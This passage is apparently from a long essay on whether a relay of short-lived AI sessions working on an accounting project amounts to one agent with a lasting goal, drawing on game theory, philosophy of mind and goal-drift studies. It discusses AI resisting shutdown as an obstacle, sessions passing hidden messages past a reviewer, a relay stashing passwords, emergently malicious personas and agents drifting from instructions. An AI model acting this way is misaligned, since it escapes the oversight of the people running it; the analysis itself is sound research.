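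The critics mostly accepted that a system could steer in this way, but they disputed what followed from this. One asked why people couldn't just ask a model, at each step, which action would do the most for an outcome X. They could ask again whenever something unexpected happened, so they wouldn't need a complete plan in advance, and the next day they could ask about Y instead. A relay works in much the same way, because the harness presents the specification again at the start of every session.

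A related criticism was that the argument uses "want" in two senses. By Soares's definition, any system that overcomes the obstacles in a long task wants to complete it. People worry about an AI whose wants lead it to undermine tests and safety measures. The first kind of wanting doesn't imply the second if anyone can change what the system wants by changing its prompt. If the company edits the specification at noon, the session that starts at one o'clock will presumably work toward the new version.

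Soares makes two further claims that might close the gap. He thinks a trained system is very unlikely to end up with exactly the target its designers intended. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people came to want good meals and the admiration of friends, and they later invented birth control. He also thinks a system that is very good at overcoming obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. For a chain to behave like this, its target would have to survive an edit to the specification, so it would have to be stored elsewhere, such as in the model's trained dispositions or in the notes. Soares's argument doesn't show that relays have such a target, but it is a reason to look for one in those places.

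The kind of obstacle a system can overcome also matters. One commenter observed that a chess program makes excellent long-range plans but does nothing if its opponent flips the board over. The accounting relay might likewise get past every bug and still stop at once when the company cancels the project. It would "want" the software only in the sense that it works around technical problems, which gives no one a reason to fear it.

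The range of obstacles the relay handles itself can grow, however. Whenever the relay gets stuck, an employee has to step in, so the company saves money if the relay can request its own permissions or chase a supplier for a missing file. Another commenter worried that if developers add such abilities often enough, the whole system could become dangerous even if nobody trains a model with goals about the outside world. This seems to me the most plausible way for Soares's argument to apply to relays, because it depends on ordinary commercial decisions rather than a hidden goal in the model.

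Another participant predicted that AI would do long tasks, such as writing novels with foreshadowing, without goals that carried over from one situation to another. He thought the systems could be about as tool-like as GPT-4. But he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept, and a critic replied that this was almost the whole disagreement.

### A million steps without a surprise

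*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a system can complete a very long task without any of its parts planning far ahead. The experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for the 20 disks in the experiment. When reasoning models of the time tried to write out the whole solution, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

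Meyerson and colleagues used instances that were about as short-lived as possible. They gave each move to a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model returned one move and the resulting positions, which went into the prompt for the next call.

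A single wrong move would have ruined the solution, so the software made the calls vote. It asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were often signs that the model had become confused. If a call is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, a required lead of *k* votes gives the right answer with probability

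1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

Suppose one call in a thousand is wrong. Without voting, the chance of making a million correct moves is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises it to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. This assumes that errors are independent, which was roughly true. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model never got the same step wrong in both. During the full experiment, one step took 18 rounds of voting, but the system completed all the moves without an error.

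The experiment shows that a long task can be completed without any component that has a long horizon, since each call had to find only the next move. But it provides little evidence about Soares's claim, which concerns surprises, because the puzzle has none. Nobody moved a disk between calls to see whether the chain would recover, and a fixed rule for the standard puzzle might not work from an arbitrary position. Voting also kept mistakes out of the record, so the chain never had to recover from one, whereas in the accounting project, session 23 has to fix session 22's mistakes.

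The puzzle also avoids Ngo's problem. The next call needs only the positions of the disks and the previous move, so nothing important gets lost at a handoff. *LEAD* (2026) used the same one-step method as a baseline on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of colored pieces swap places on a one-dimensional board. A short description gives the complete state of that puzzle too, but it could not do so for a half-finished accounting system.

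Meyerson and colleagues were clear that they had tested execution, not insight, since they supplied the strategy in every prompt. I think the goal of reaching the final position came from the people who set up the puzzle and the prompt, and I see no reason to attribute it to the chain, even though the chain completed a million moves.

Voting would be hard to apply to hour-long sessions. It worked because two correct calls gave exactly the same answer, and the chance of a match shrinks quickly as each call makes more decisions. If a session makes 300 choices and each has a 99% chance of matching a reference solution, only about one session in twenty will match it throughout. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two different answers are equivalent. That might help with a small function but would be harder for a whole tax module.

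They also tried a more general version, in which some agents split a task into two simpler ones and others voted on the proposed split. It gave promising results on multiplying large numbers. They argue that if important real-world problems can be divided this finely, each call will have little context and little effect, which makes auditing easier and collusion harder. This is close to what Drexler hoped for. They leave open which problems can be divided this way, and multiplication is a favorable case because it can be done one digit at a time.

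### One player who forgets

Game theory offers a more formal reason to treat a relay as one agent. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern treated each pair of bridge partners as a single player. The partners share a score but can't see each other's cards, so this player knows North's cards when it plays for North but has forgotten them when it plays for South. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Battigalli and Generoso (2022) point out in *Information Flows and Memory in Games* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework didn't assume that players remember everything.

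Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, state the equivalence precisely for games between two teams. The members of a team all receive the same payoff and can agree on a plan before the game, but during it they can communicate only through moves that others observe. We can then replace the team with one coordinator who makes every member's decisions, knowing at each one only what that member would know. Every plan for the team corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator.

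Suppose that all fifty sessions in the accounting project have the same payoff *u*, which depends only on the finished software. The relay is then one player that makes every decision and forgets, at each handoff, whatever the notes and code leave out. The specification and the model's training take the place of the agreed plan. On this view, short lifetimes don't rule out a single agent.

The notes determine how forgetful the relay is. Battigalli and Generoso prove that a player who remembers the latest message is in the same position as one with perfect memory, provided every message the player receives carries all the information from earlier messages and actions. A relay with complete notes would be equivalent to one long run that forgot nothing. This helps with the puzzle about compaction, because what matters is which information gets through, not whether the engineer calls the next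 stretch a new instance. But the theorem assumes that the player can fully process a message of any complexity. A model with a limited context window can't, and the chains in the artificial worlds lost a good deal of what their members had learned.

Agreeing on a plan beforehand can help a team a lot. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, Ann learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and announces a bit in public. Her teammate Bob and an opponent then each guess the secret. Ann and Bob win only if Bob is right and the opponent is wrong. If they can't coordinate, the opponent understands Ann's announcement as well as Bob does, and they can't expect to win more than a quarter of the time. But if they secretly flip a coin before the game and agree that Ann will tell the truth on heads and lie on tails, Bob always knows the secret while the opponent has to guess, so Ann and Bob win half the time.

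In a relay, the opponent might be a reviewer who reads every note. Two sessions with a shared secret could exchange a message that looked harmless to the reviewer. Instances of one model have the same training, which might supply something like the coin. However, the mathematics doesn't show that real models can use their training this way.

The equivalence also works in the other direction, so it doesn't show that the relay is one agent. Carminati and colleagues prove that we can turn any player with imperfect recall into a team by assigning each of its states of information to a different person. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes an approach, dating back to Harold Kuhn in 1953, that treats a forgetful player as several instantiations acting independently on the player's behalf. We can describe the accounting relay as one forgetful player or as fifty teammates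 with the same decisions and payoffs, so the equivalence allows us to treat the chain as one agent but gives us no reason to prefer that description.

Even with a shared payoff, a team can get stuck where no member gains by changing alone, although all would gain by changing together. Suppose every session keeps its notes in one long file, and the finished software scores 6 out of 10. If every session kept a separate file for each module, the software would score 9. But if only one session switches, its successors don't look for the new files, and the score falls to 5. So each session has a reason to keep using the long file. A coordinator choosing a policy for the whole relay would switch to separate files, and an engineer could make the same change by adding a line to the specification.

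Forgetting can also make it necessary to act at random. Suppose the relay must import the customer list exactly once in sessions 4 and 5, but the notes have failed and neither session can tell which one it is. Any fixed policy fails, because both sessions would follow it and the customers would be imported either twice or not at all. The best the relay can do is have each session flip a coin, which produces exactly one import half the time. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) observes that a single player with perfect recall never strictly needs to randomize, while a forgetful one might have to. A harness that numbers the sessions would solve the problem, because the plan could then assign the import to session 4.

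Finding the best plan is hard in general. Carminati and colleagues give a method whose worst-case size grows with (*b* + 1)<sup>*k*+1</sup>, where *b* is the largest number of options at any decision and *k* measures how much information the player can forget. With ten options, each increase of one in *k* multiplies that bound by eleven. A session that writes code has far more than ten options, so the fact that its members share a goal is not enough reason to expect a real relay to play optimally.

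Most importantly, the theory assumes a common payoff. The fact that a relay has fifty sessions doesn't show that they share *u*. If each session's payoff depends only on its own item, the sessions aren't a team in this sense, and the equivalence doesn't apply to them.

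## Other candidates for the agent: the conversation thread, the character, the harness and the people in charge

Game theory doesn't settle whether the accounting relay is one agent or fifty. Some philosophers and AI researchers instead look for the agent in the thread of memory that runs through a conversation, the character a model plays, the software around the model, or the people who set the task. Most of the philosophers have chatbots in mind and ask what a user is talking to. But a long chat, like a relay, passes between machines and sometimes between models.

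Two handoffs in the accounting project show the differences. In the first, session 18 uses the same model as session 17 but receives only a page of notes. In the second, the engineer switches to another company's model halfway through session 17, and the new model receives the whole transcript so far.

### A thread of memory

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, thinks that what a user talks to is a quasi-agent, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as though it had the belief, whether or not it has a mind. Even a robot vacuum cleaner that steers around a sofa has a quasi-belief that something is in the way, so it would be surprising if a relay that corrects its own invoices had no quasi-desires.

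In the abstract for a Simons Foundation seminar with the same title as his 2025 paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes these quasi-agents as virtual entities tied to threads of conversational memory. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on mechanical questions and leaves out phenomenology, meaning what experience is like. The objection is fair if the question is whether chatbots feel anything, but the mechanical questions are the useful ones for deciding whether a relay is one agent.

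*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out Chalmers's criteria for choosing among the candidates. The right one should process the user's messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and form a single system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent and match those we would attribute to it from its replies. The model itself fits these criteria poorly because it is an abstract function that behaves very differently in different conversations and doesn't change during any of them. The hardware also fits poorly, because one message may go to a server in New York and the next to one in Texas, and a single processor can handle many conversations at once.

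A better candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. But some services switch models mid-conversation, and Chalmers wants the user's conversation partner to survive the switch. He therefore settles on the thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversational context from the one before. He compares such virtual entities to the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which stays the same cart although no single machine holds it. He also draws parallels with *Severance*, a television series about office workers whose memories of work and home are kept separate, so that one brain has two threads.

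The thread continues when the engineer changes models in session 17, since the new model takes over the full context. It is less clear whether it does when only a page of notes is passed on. The accounting project consists of fifty threads if a thread requires the context itself, but only one if a digest is enough. Chalmers's view avoids the oddity of treating a relay and compaction differently, since both pass on a summary, but it leaves open how much memory must be passed on for a thread to continue.

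### A character in the conversation

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, denies that anything persists behind the character a chatbot plays. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he points out that ten data centers might handle ten steps of a conversation, with only the text connecting them. He compares this to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. Nobody would accept a doctor's claim that patients would have the same doctor at every visit if each doctor left the next a full transcript. Birch allows that a model might have momentary mental states within a single step, but he thinks users only imagine a lasting companion.

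Session 18 is like Birch's second doctor, except that it has no transcript. On Birch's view, no mind lasts from session 17 to session 18 or survives the change of model. But his argument gives no special reason to doubt the relay, because one continuous fifty-hour session would also pass between machines and so would contain no lasting mind.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against Birch that the character arises in the exchange between user and model, as each tries to predict the other. They rely on Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which exists if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every detail. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a small shape called a glider appears to travel across the grid, and we can predict where it will be without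 calculating every cell. Keeling and Street think that we can likewise predict what a chatbot's character will write by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

An argument for treating the character as the agent has to rule out imaginary friends. In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. If a second castaway arrived, the two men could disagree about what Wilson wanted and have no way to find out who was right. A chatbot's character responds to users, so they can test their expectations of it. Two users who expect it to refuse a request can make the request, see what happens, and, if they were wrong, correct their expectations in the same direction.

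A character of this kind can outlast the model that produces it. Keeling and Street compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men hold in turn. Continuity requires later mental states to build on earlier ones, and it fails only if the new model can't represent the character's psychology and write accordingly. The character in session 17 therefore survives the change of model if the other company's model can carry on in the same way. But if someone tricks a model into abruptly dropping its usual behavior, Keeling and Street think a new character may have replaced the old one, even though the model is the same.

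They grant that Birch's two doctors aren't continuous, because the second isn't a copy of the first with the same memories. Two runs of one model on the same transcript are much closer to being such copies. Session 18 falls between these cases, since it has the same trained dispositions as session 17 but only a page of memories. The character continues if the notes record enough of session 17's beliefs and plans for session 18 to build on. The warning about refunds helps, but session 18 loses any suspicion about the invoice code that session 17 never wrote down.

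Keeling and Street also discuss a case that bears on whether to count one mind or fifty. Roberta and Callum play *Dungeons & Dragons* as a ruthless queen and a long-winded bard. We can predict the game by attributing minds to the two players, without attributing two more to their characters. The players' minds also explain what happens when Roberta breaks character and Callum stops to argue about the rules. Keeling and Street prefer descriptions that use fewer minds and work in more situations, so they conclude that the queen and the bard have no minds of their own.

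The two preferences conflict in the accounting relay. Describing the relay as one programmer who wants working software requires only one mind instead of fifty. But suppose the notes from session 17 fail to save, and session 18 writes new notes that contradict the existing code. We would expect this mistake from fifty workers who know only what they have read. A single programmer with a normal memory wouldn't make it, though one with amnesia might. Which description is better may depend on how often the handoffs fail.

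A third possibility is that we don't need psychology to explain the relay. Keeling and Street accept that some characters are too thin to count as having minds. If a user tells a model to be a pirate and it produces a few pirate phrases, the instruction explains the result well enough. Similarly, we may be able to predict most of the accounting project from knowing that each session does the next unfinished item. But that wouldn't let us predict how session 17 tracks down a rounding error, and there it becomes useful to talk about beliefs and plans.

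### The model's internal states

Beckmann and Butlin think Birch overlooks the information that passes between the steps of a conversation. As a model reads or writes each token (a word or part of a word), it stores internal values in a key-value cache that later steps can look up. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links from the first hundred tokens to the next one, each carrying 128 numbers. Birch points out that many models send text through different sub-networks. Beckmann and Butlin reply that all the tokens share the layers that look up earlier information, so the links remain.

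Some of what passes along these links resembles an intention. When researchers at Anthropic gave a Claude model a line about grabbing a carrot and asked for a rhyme, the model ended its next line with "rabbit". An internal feature for that word was active before the model began the line and shaped the words leading up to it, although the text up to that point didn't contain the plan.

Moving a conversation between servers doesn't destroy such plans, even if the new server has to rebuild the cache, because the same model reading the same transcript produces the same internal values, apart from tiny rounding differences. A different model can't use the old values and has to compute its own. Beckmann and Butlin imagine switching models after the first two words of the second line, "His hunger". The new model may plan a different rhyme and write that the hunger "grew into a lifelong habit". They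 conclude that a conversation with two models probably contains two minds in succession, and so prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread.

On this view, a new mind takes over in session 17 when the engineer switches models, even though the transcript is complete. Another starts in session 18, which uses the same model, because a page of notes isn't enough to reconstruct what session 17 was doing internally. If session 17 was leaning toward a particular way of handling refunds and hadn't written it down, that inclination is lost. By the same reasoning, a new mind also takes over during compaction whenever a summary replaces the text from which the model could rebuild its internal states. Avoiding a formal handoff therefore isn't enough to keep one agent going for fifty hours.

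Beckmann and Butlin also consider personas, by which they mean stable characters that a model adopts repeatedly, such as the helpful assistant. According to Anthropic, models learn personas because they are trained to predict text, much of which comes from people with recognizable patterns of behavior. Some of the evidence that personas have an internal basis comes from unintended effects of training. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave malicious answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while a version trained on secure code gave none. Later work traced such changes to particular directions in a model's internal activity. Adding activity along such a direction produced the malicious persona, and subtracting it suppressed the persona.

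A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that the cache helps to maintain a persona. They took a conversation in which an open model, Qwen 3 32B, had drifted into describing itself as conscious, and shifted the cached values for the model's own earlier replies toward the assistant persona without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials with the original cache and a language model in all ten with the edited one. This is only one conversation with one model, but the text was identical in both conditions, so something besides the words was maintaining the persona.

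On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active, so the fifty sessions would contain at least fifty minds. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a persona wherever it appears. All fifty sessions would then belong to one mind, but so would thousands of unrelated chats with the same assistant. That mind is too large to be the relay, and it has no particular goal involving accounting software.

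In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) compares an AI's character to a musician's style. Listeners can recognize an unfamiliar guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour even when someone else is playing it. Similarly, an AI character can appear in several systems, and a system can change character. A recognizable coding style common to sessions 17 and 18 would show that they share a character, but it wouldn't make them one agent. *The Artificial Self* goes further, arguing that human concepts such as self and agent often fit AI systems badly.

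### Too unstable to be an agent

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that there is a stable agent to locate. They set four conditions for treating something as an agent: it must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same thing during a run, remain the same thing across runs, and be reasonably consistent in what it says and does.

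Language models make these conditions hard to meet. They keep no record of earlier exchanges, and they can answer the same question differently each time. A small change in wording may change the answer a great deal, and all their information about their surroundings has to arrive as text. Giving a model a memory doesn't solve these problems, because the memory is only more text in the prompt. It may also make the boundaries between agents less clear, since two agents can share a model and differ only in their files, and one agent can switch between sets of files. If the accounting company gave session 30 the payroll project's notes by mistake, it would be hard to say which relay session 30 belonged to.

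Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies vary too. They answer that a person's identity doesn't depend on how anyone describes them, and that stable legal practices sustain a company as formal code sustains an ordinary computer program. But a relay has similar supports. In the accounting project, the specification is a fixed file, the tests are formal code, and the harness applies the same rules every hour. These could make the whole relay more stable than any of its sessions, just as a company can be more predictable than its staff.

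Later results also weaken the claim that randomness prevents sustained work. Meyerson and colleagues' million-move solution and Carlini's compiler both show that a system can be consistent even when its components are not. Perrier and Bennett make a stronger case when they recommend measuring how stable each system is instead of assuming that it behaves like a normal agent.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes a more generous view of language agents, systems that combine a language model with memory and the ability to act. It concludes that they can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical theories. On Jerry Fodor's, for example, beliefs and desires are states with content that cause behavior and interact roughly as we ordinarily assume they do. The note that amounts must be in whole cents fits this description surprisingly well. It is either true or false, and it affects the code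 that session 18 writes, but only in combination with something like a desire to pass the tests. Philosophers who think that beliefs require an inner organization like ours may still deny that the note is a belief.

If a note can be a belief, then some of the relay's beliefs are stored outside the model and last longer than any instance. The relay would have a mental life of sorts, even though each session starts with an empty context. That mental life wouldn't be very private, since the engineer could read the notes and change a belief by editing them.

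### The harness

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) is about where control sits in such a system. A language model learns mainly to predict text, and an engineered runtime, such as the harness, turns that text into action and applies rules about permissions, retries and stopping. The title uses Descartes's division between mind and body only as a label for this design. In a brain, the parts that predict aren't separate from the parts that move muscles and store memories, whereas in a model with a harness, anything that passes between prediction and control has to become text.

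Much of what looks like determination in a relay comes from the runtime. Instances on the accounting project keep returning to its unfinished items, and Carlini's instances kept working on the compiler, partly because a loop in the software started one session after another. Such persistence is evidence of wanting by Soares's behaviorist definition, yet an engineer could end it by deleting a line of code. The relay needs both the loop and a capable model to steer around obstacles. Without a model that can work out why refunds fail across two tax years, the loop would repeat the same failure forever.

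*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* reports that the same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on how the runtime formats prompts, saves memory and handles errors. A minor change to the accounting harness might therefore make the relay much more capable without any change to the model. Separating the model from the runtime also gives engineers a convenient place to add limits, because every action passes through software that people can read.

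Control can shift between people, the harness and the model. Drexler's services keep it with people, while a fully integrated agent would learn its own rules for remembering, stopping and recovering from mistakes. Relays are in between, but developers increasingly train models on the results of long sequences of tool use, and the models absorb rules that used to be in the harness. In one small example, Anthropic's harness reset the context for Sonnet 4.5, but Opus 4.5 mostly didn't need the resets. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that more control will move into models unless someone deliberately resists it. The harness would then be a weaker candidate for the agent, and an auditor would learn less from its code about what the relay would do.

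### The people in charge

Another view is that people do the acting and only delegate parts of it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a language model can produce useful statements without making any commitments. People decide whether an answer is correct and are accountable for relying on it, and an answer has no standing until someone takes it up. If the sales-tax calculation is wrong and the company underpays, the tax authority will demand the money from the company. It can't demand an explanation from session 17, which ended months ago, and replacing the model wouldn't settle the debt.

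Fenoglio thinks this doesn't depend on how capable the model is. Similarly, he says an AI with an elaborate internal model of the world may work out which details matter to a task, but its designer set the task. He compares the person using AI to an airline pilot, who remains essential however sophisticated the aircraft becomes. If we remove the pilot, we get a different kind of system, in which nobody is responsible for judgment.

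This is a plausible account of responsibility, but the company can't use it to predict what its relay will do. Fenoglio says that no behavior could show that a system has taken on commitments, because whether it has depends on its place in a human practice. By this test, a relay that hid a password in its notes might have the same standing as one that never would. The company can also be responsible for the relay without controlling it, since it is still liable for the software after the engineer has stopped reading the notes.

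Delegation can be tight or loose. In the accounting project, people wrote every item in the specification, so it is natural to call the goal theirs. In Mishra-Sharma's scientific project, people chose the subject and could stop the work, but Claude could edit the plan, so earlier sessions could set some of the targets for later ones.

### Dividing up an agent

Many of these views are about different parts of the same system. *Decomposing Agency* lists four things an agent needs, which can come from separate components: goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan, and the means to act. A person usually has all four. But a patient can get plans from a doctor, and an employer who hires someone to build a website supplies the goal and leaves the planning to the employee. A company can have a legal goal of making money for its shareholders while its directors do the planning.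 The accounting project also divides these four things.

| What an agent needs | Where the accounting relay gets it |
|---|---|
| Goals | The engineer's specification, plus any aims the model acquired in training |
| Understanding of the situation | Notes, code and test results, once an instance has read them |
| Planning | The current instance, within an order of work that the specification sets |
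| Means to act | Tools and permissions in the harness |

Fenoglio focuses mainly on the first row, since people wrote the specification and are responsible for the outcome. Chalmers's thread corresponds to the second, because it depends on what memory passes along. Beckmann and Butlin's internal states account for much of the third, and the Cartesian account highlights the fourth. Proponents of all four views could accept the whole table and still disagree about which part to call the agent, much as people might disagree about whether a company is really its shareholders, its directors or its staff.

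One entry in the table is disputed, however, because the specification may not supply all of the goals. *Decomposing Agency* accepts that planning without aims of one's own is possible in principle, since a homeowner can work out how a burglar would break in without wanting to steal anything. But developers may find it hard to build a strong general planner that hasn't picked up some aims during training. If the planner has such aims, deleting the specification wouldn't remove every goal from the relay.

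In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit give conditions under which a group is an agent in its own right. An agent must have representations of how things are, motivations that specify how things should be, and the ability to process both and act when the world doesn't match its motivations. It must also be reasonably rational, so that its representations respond to evidence, its attitudes fit together and its actions follow from them. This last condition is hard for groups to meet. Suppose three judges vote separately on whether there was a contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable. Each judge can be consistent while the majority finds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but that the defendant is not liable.

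The accounting relay's notes and test results serve as its representations. Its specification serves as its motivation, if we accept that someone else can write it, as founders do when they set out a company's purpose. The sessions do the processing and act on the code. Whether the relay is rational enough depends on the handoffs. It doesn't vote, so it avoids the judges' problem, but session 30 might still contradict earlier sessions by returning to decimal fractions because the note about whole cents has dropped out of the file. The relay meets the conditions fairly well if later sessions usually notice and repair such conflicts, but not if the conflicts pile up.

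A relay that meets List and Pettit's conditions is an agent in their sense, but its sessions can be agents too, as the members of a committee are. The conditions also don't require a group to care about its own survival, so a relay could meet them and still stop without resistance when the company cancels the project.

### Where the views predict different behavior

Birch could agree with Keeling and Street about every line that session 18 will write and still disagree with them about whether one character lasted from session 17 to session 18, because they have different views of what it takes to be a continuing mind. Similarly, when the model changes, Chalmers's thread and Beckmann and Butlin's virtual instance are both compatible with the new model reading the old text and building new internal states. The question is whether to count one partner or two. The answers may matter for the welfare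 of AI systems, and Fenoglio's matters for liability, but the engineer can't use any of them to predict what will happen after the switch.

The source of the relay's aims does matter. Suppose several sessions have been saving passwords they don't need. If a line in the notes prompts this, another company's model might well continue the habit after a handoff, but the habit should stop once someone cleans up the notes. If the habit comes from the original model's training, it should return even with clean notes, and it may appear in the payroll project too. Calling the relay one agent doesn't help distinguish these cases.

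Beckmann and Butlin's work also suggests that if session 17 drifts into an unusual persona, part of what sustains it is in the cache, which doesn't cross the handoff. Session 18 should therefore start close to the normal assistant unless the notes push it the other way. A single long run that keeps its full history has no such break, so it should be more likely to stay in the unusual persona. This would be an advantage of short runs whether or not anyone calls the chain an agent.

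If Perrier and Bennett's doubts are right, running the accounting project ten times with slightly different wording in the notes should sometimes lead to different aims as well as different code. If the relay instead steers steadily toward the finished software, the ten runs should take different routes to the same fifty passing tests. The Cartesian account implies that changing the harness's rules for retrying and stopping could alter these results as much as changing the model would, though less so as models learn to decide for themselves when to retry and stop.

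## Whether one goal survives the handoffs

Ten runs of the accounting project can all end with the same fifty tests passing only if something directs each new session toward that result. An instance that starts with an empty context doesn't know what the company wants. It has to learn this from the specification, the notes or the half-finished software. It also has whatever general aims the model acquired in training.

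### What carries the goal

The specification is the most reliable way to pass on the goal, as long as each session reads the original. Session 50 then reads the same words as session 1, even if session 12 misread them.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) shows that whether agents keep following a rule depends heavily on where it is stored. Chen gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, let the harness summarize the earlier conversation, and then asked for something the rule forbade. While the rule was in full view, none of the seven models broke it. After a summary, they broke it 30% of the time. In a further test of company rules with three models, the violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule had come from a user's message and by 45 when it had come from a memory entry. It didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which the harness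 did not summarize.

An instruction given only in the conversation lasts only if every summary repeats it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) told models to rebuild existing programs without copying the original, using the internet, or submitting work derived from the original. These three rules appeared once, in the opening message. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary, about two from the tenth, and nearly all from the thirtieth, even though the summarizer was told to include constraints that should persist. Each summary drew on the one before, so nothing restored a lost rule.

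The models still kept building the programs, because a summary usually preserves what an agent needs to continue. In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6% of users' requirements about what to build but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. "Replace the accounting software" and "replace it without touching last year's records" are different goals, so a relay that loses the restriction has changed its goal, even if its progress reports look the same.

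Notes are easier to change than the specification, so sessions can use them to correct a misunderstanding but can also pass one on through them. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends a permanent store of decisions and discoveries that agents read at the start of every session and update at the end. This store matters most when no specification states the goal. In the artificial worlds of *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, nobody told the agents what counted as success, so each chain had to work out its own goal and pass it on. With one model, in the worlds where the loss was largest, ordinary notes contained 24% of a world's facts, compared with 47% for notes of the same length whose writers could read the complete record. Asking the writers to record evidence or revise the inherited note made little difference.

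When each new agent received the complete record instead of a note, the chain did as well as a single agent, so changing the instance did not by itself hurt performance. For the accounting relay, this suggests that session 39 should write its notes from the code, the tests and the old logs rather than revise the notes it got from session 38.

Training can carry general aims through any number of handoffs without a file, because every instance of a model starts with the same dispositions. Chen compared company rules with norms that models learn in training, such as refusing to disclose a customer's Social Security number. After a summary, violations rose by 50 points for the company rules but only 6 for the norms. However, training doesn't provide session 31 with this particular company's goals for its accounts.

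Trained dispositions can also lead an agent to violate its specification. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row. In one setting, agents working on a payment service were told to save time by relying on an earlier login check, while comments in the code urged them to check again. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions at first, but by the ninth task it was violating them in every run. It showed no comparable drift when the instructions favored security and the comments favored speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely drifted in this setting, so the effect depends on the model.

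The last carrier of the goal is the state of the work. Session 31 can infer much of its goal from thirty passing tests and twenty failing ones. Salle and colleagues think this is why summaries did so little harm to scores on their benchmarks, where agents could reread their own files. But the work doesn't show what anyone has forbidden. If session 30 deletes last year's records, session 31 won't learn from the database that the company wanted to keep them.

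An instance can also misjudge how far the work has got. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that repeated compression could weaken an agent's grasp of what it had finished, what remained, and whether to stop, even when it could look up earlier information. An instance might therefore understand the goal and still repeat finished work or stop too soon.

### The arithmetic of 49 handoffs

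The accounting project has fifty sessions and so 49 handoffs. Suppose each handoff keeps the goal intact with probability 0.98, and a relay that loses the goal never recovers it. Session 50 has the goal only if all 49 handoffs succeed, which has a probability of

0.98<sup>49</sup> ≈ 0.37.

Suppose every session rereads the original specification and has a 98% chance of understanding it. Session 50 is then as likely to have the right goal as session 1. In an intermediate case, sessions don't reread the specification, but a session that starts with the wrong goal has a 10% chance of working out the right one from the code and tests.

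| Arrangement | Chance that session 50 has the goal | Average number of sessions with the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are never repaired | 37% | 32 |
| One in ten sessions repairs an inherited error | 83% | 43 |
| Every session rereads the specification | 98% | 49 |

With rereading, a mistake lasts for an hour instead of the rest of the project, but mistakes don't become rarer. If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting through all 49 handoffs without one is still 37%.

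Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same arithmetic to whole tasks. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each stretch of work, and a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord found that this model fitted METR's data on AI agents fairly well, and suggested that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

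Ord later changed his mind and concluded that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Zhao shows that the data can't establish this either, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all relays have clear specifications and lose the goal at 1% of handoffs, while the other half have vague ones and lose it at 10%. The average risk at the first handoff is 5.5%. After twenty handoffs, most of the vague relays have failed, so the average risk among the rest is about 2.2%, although no single relay has become safer. Running each relay several times would help to distinguish a real decline in risk from differences in difficulty, under some further assumptions.

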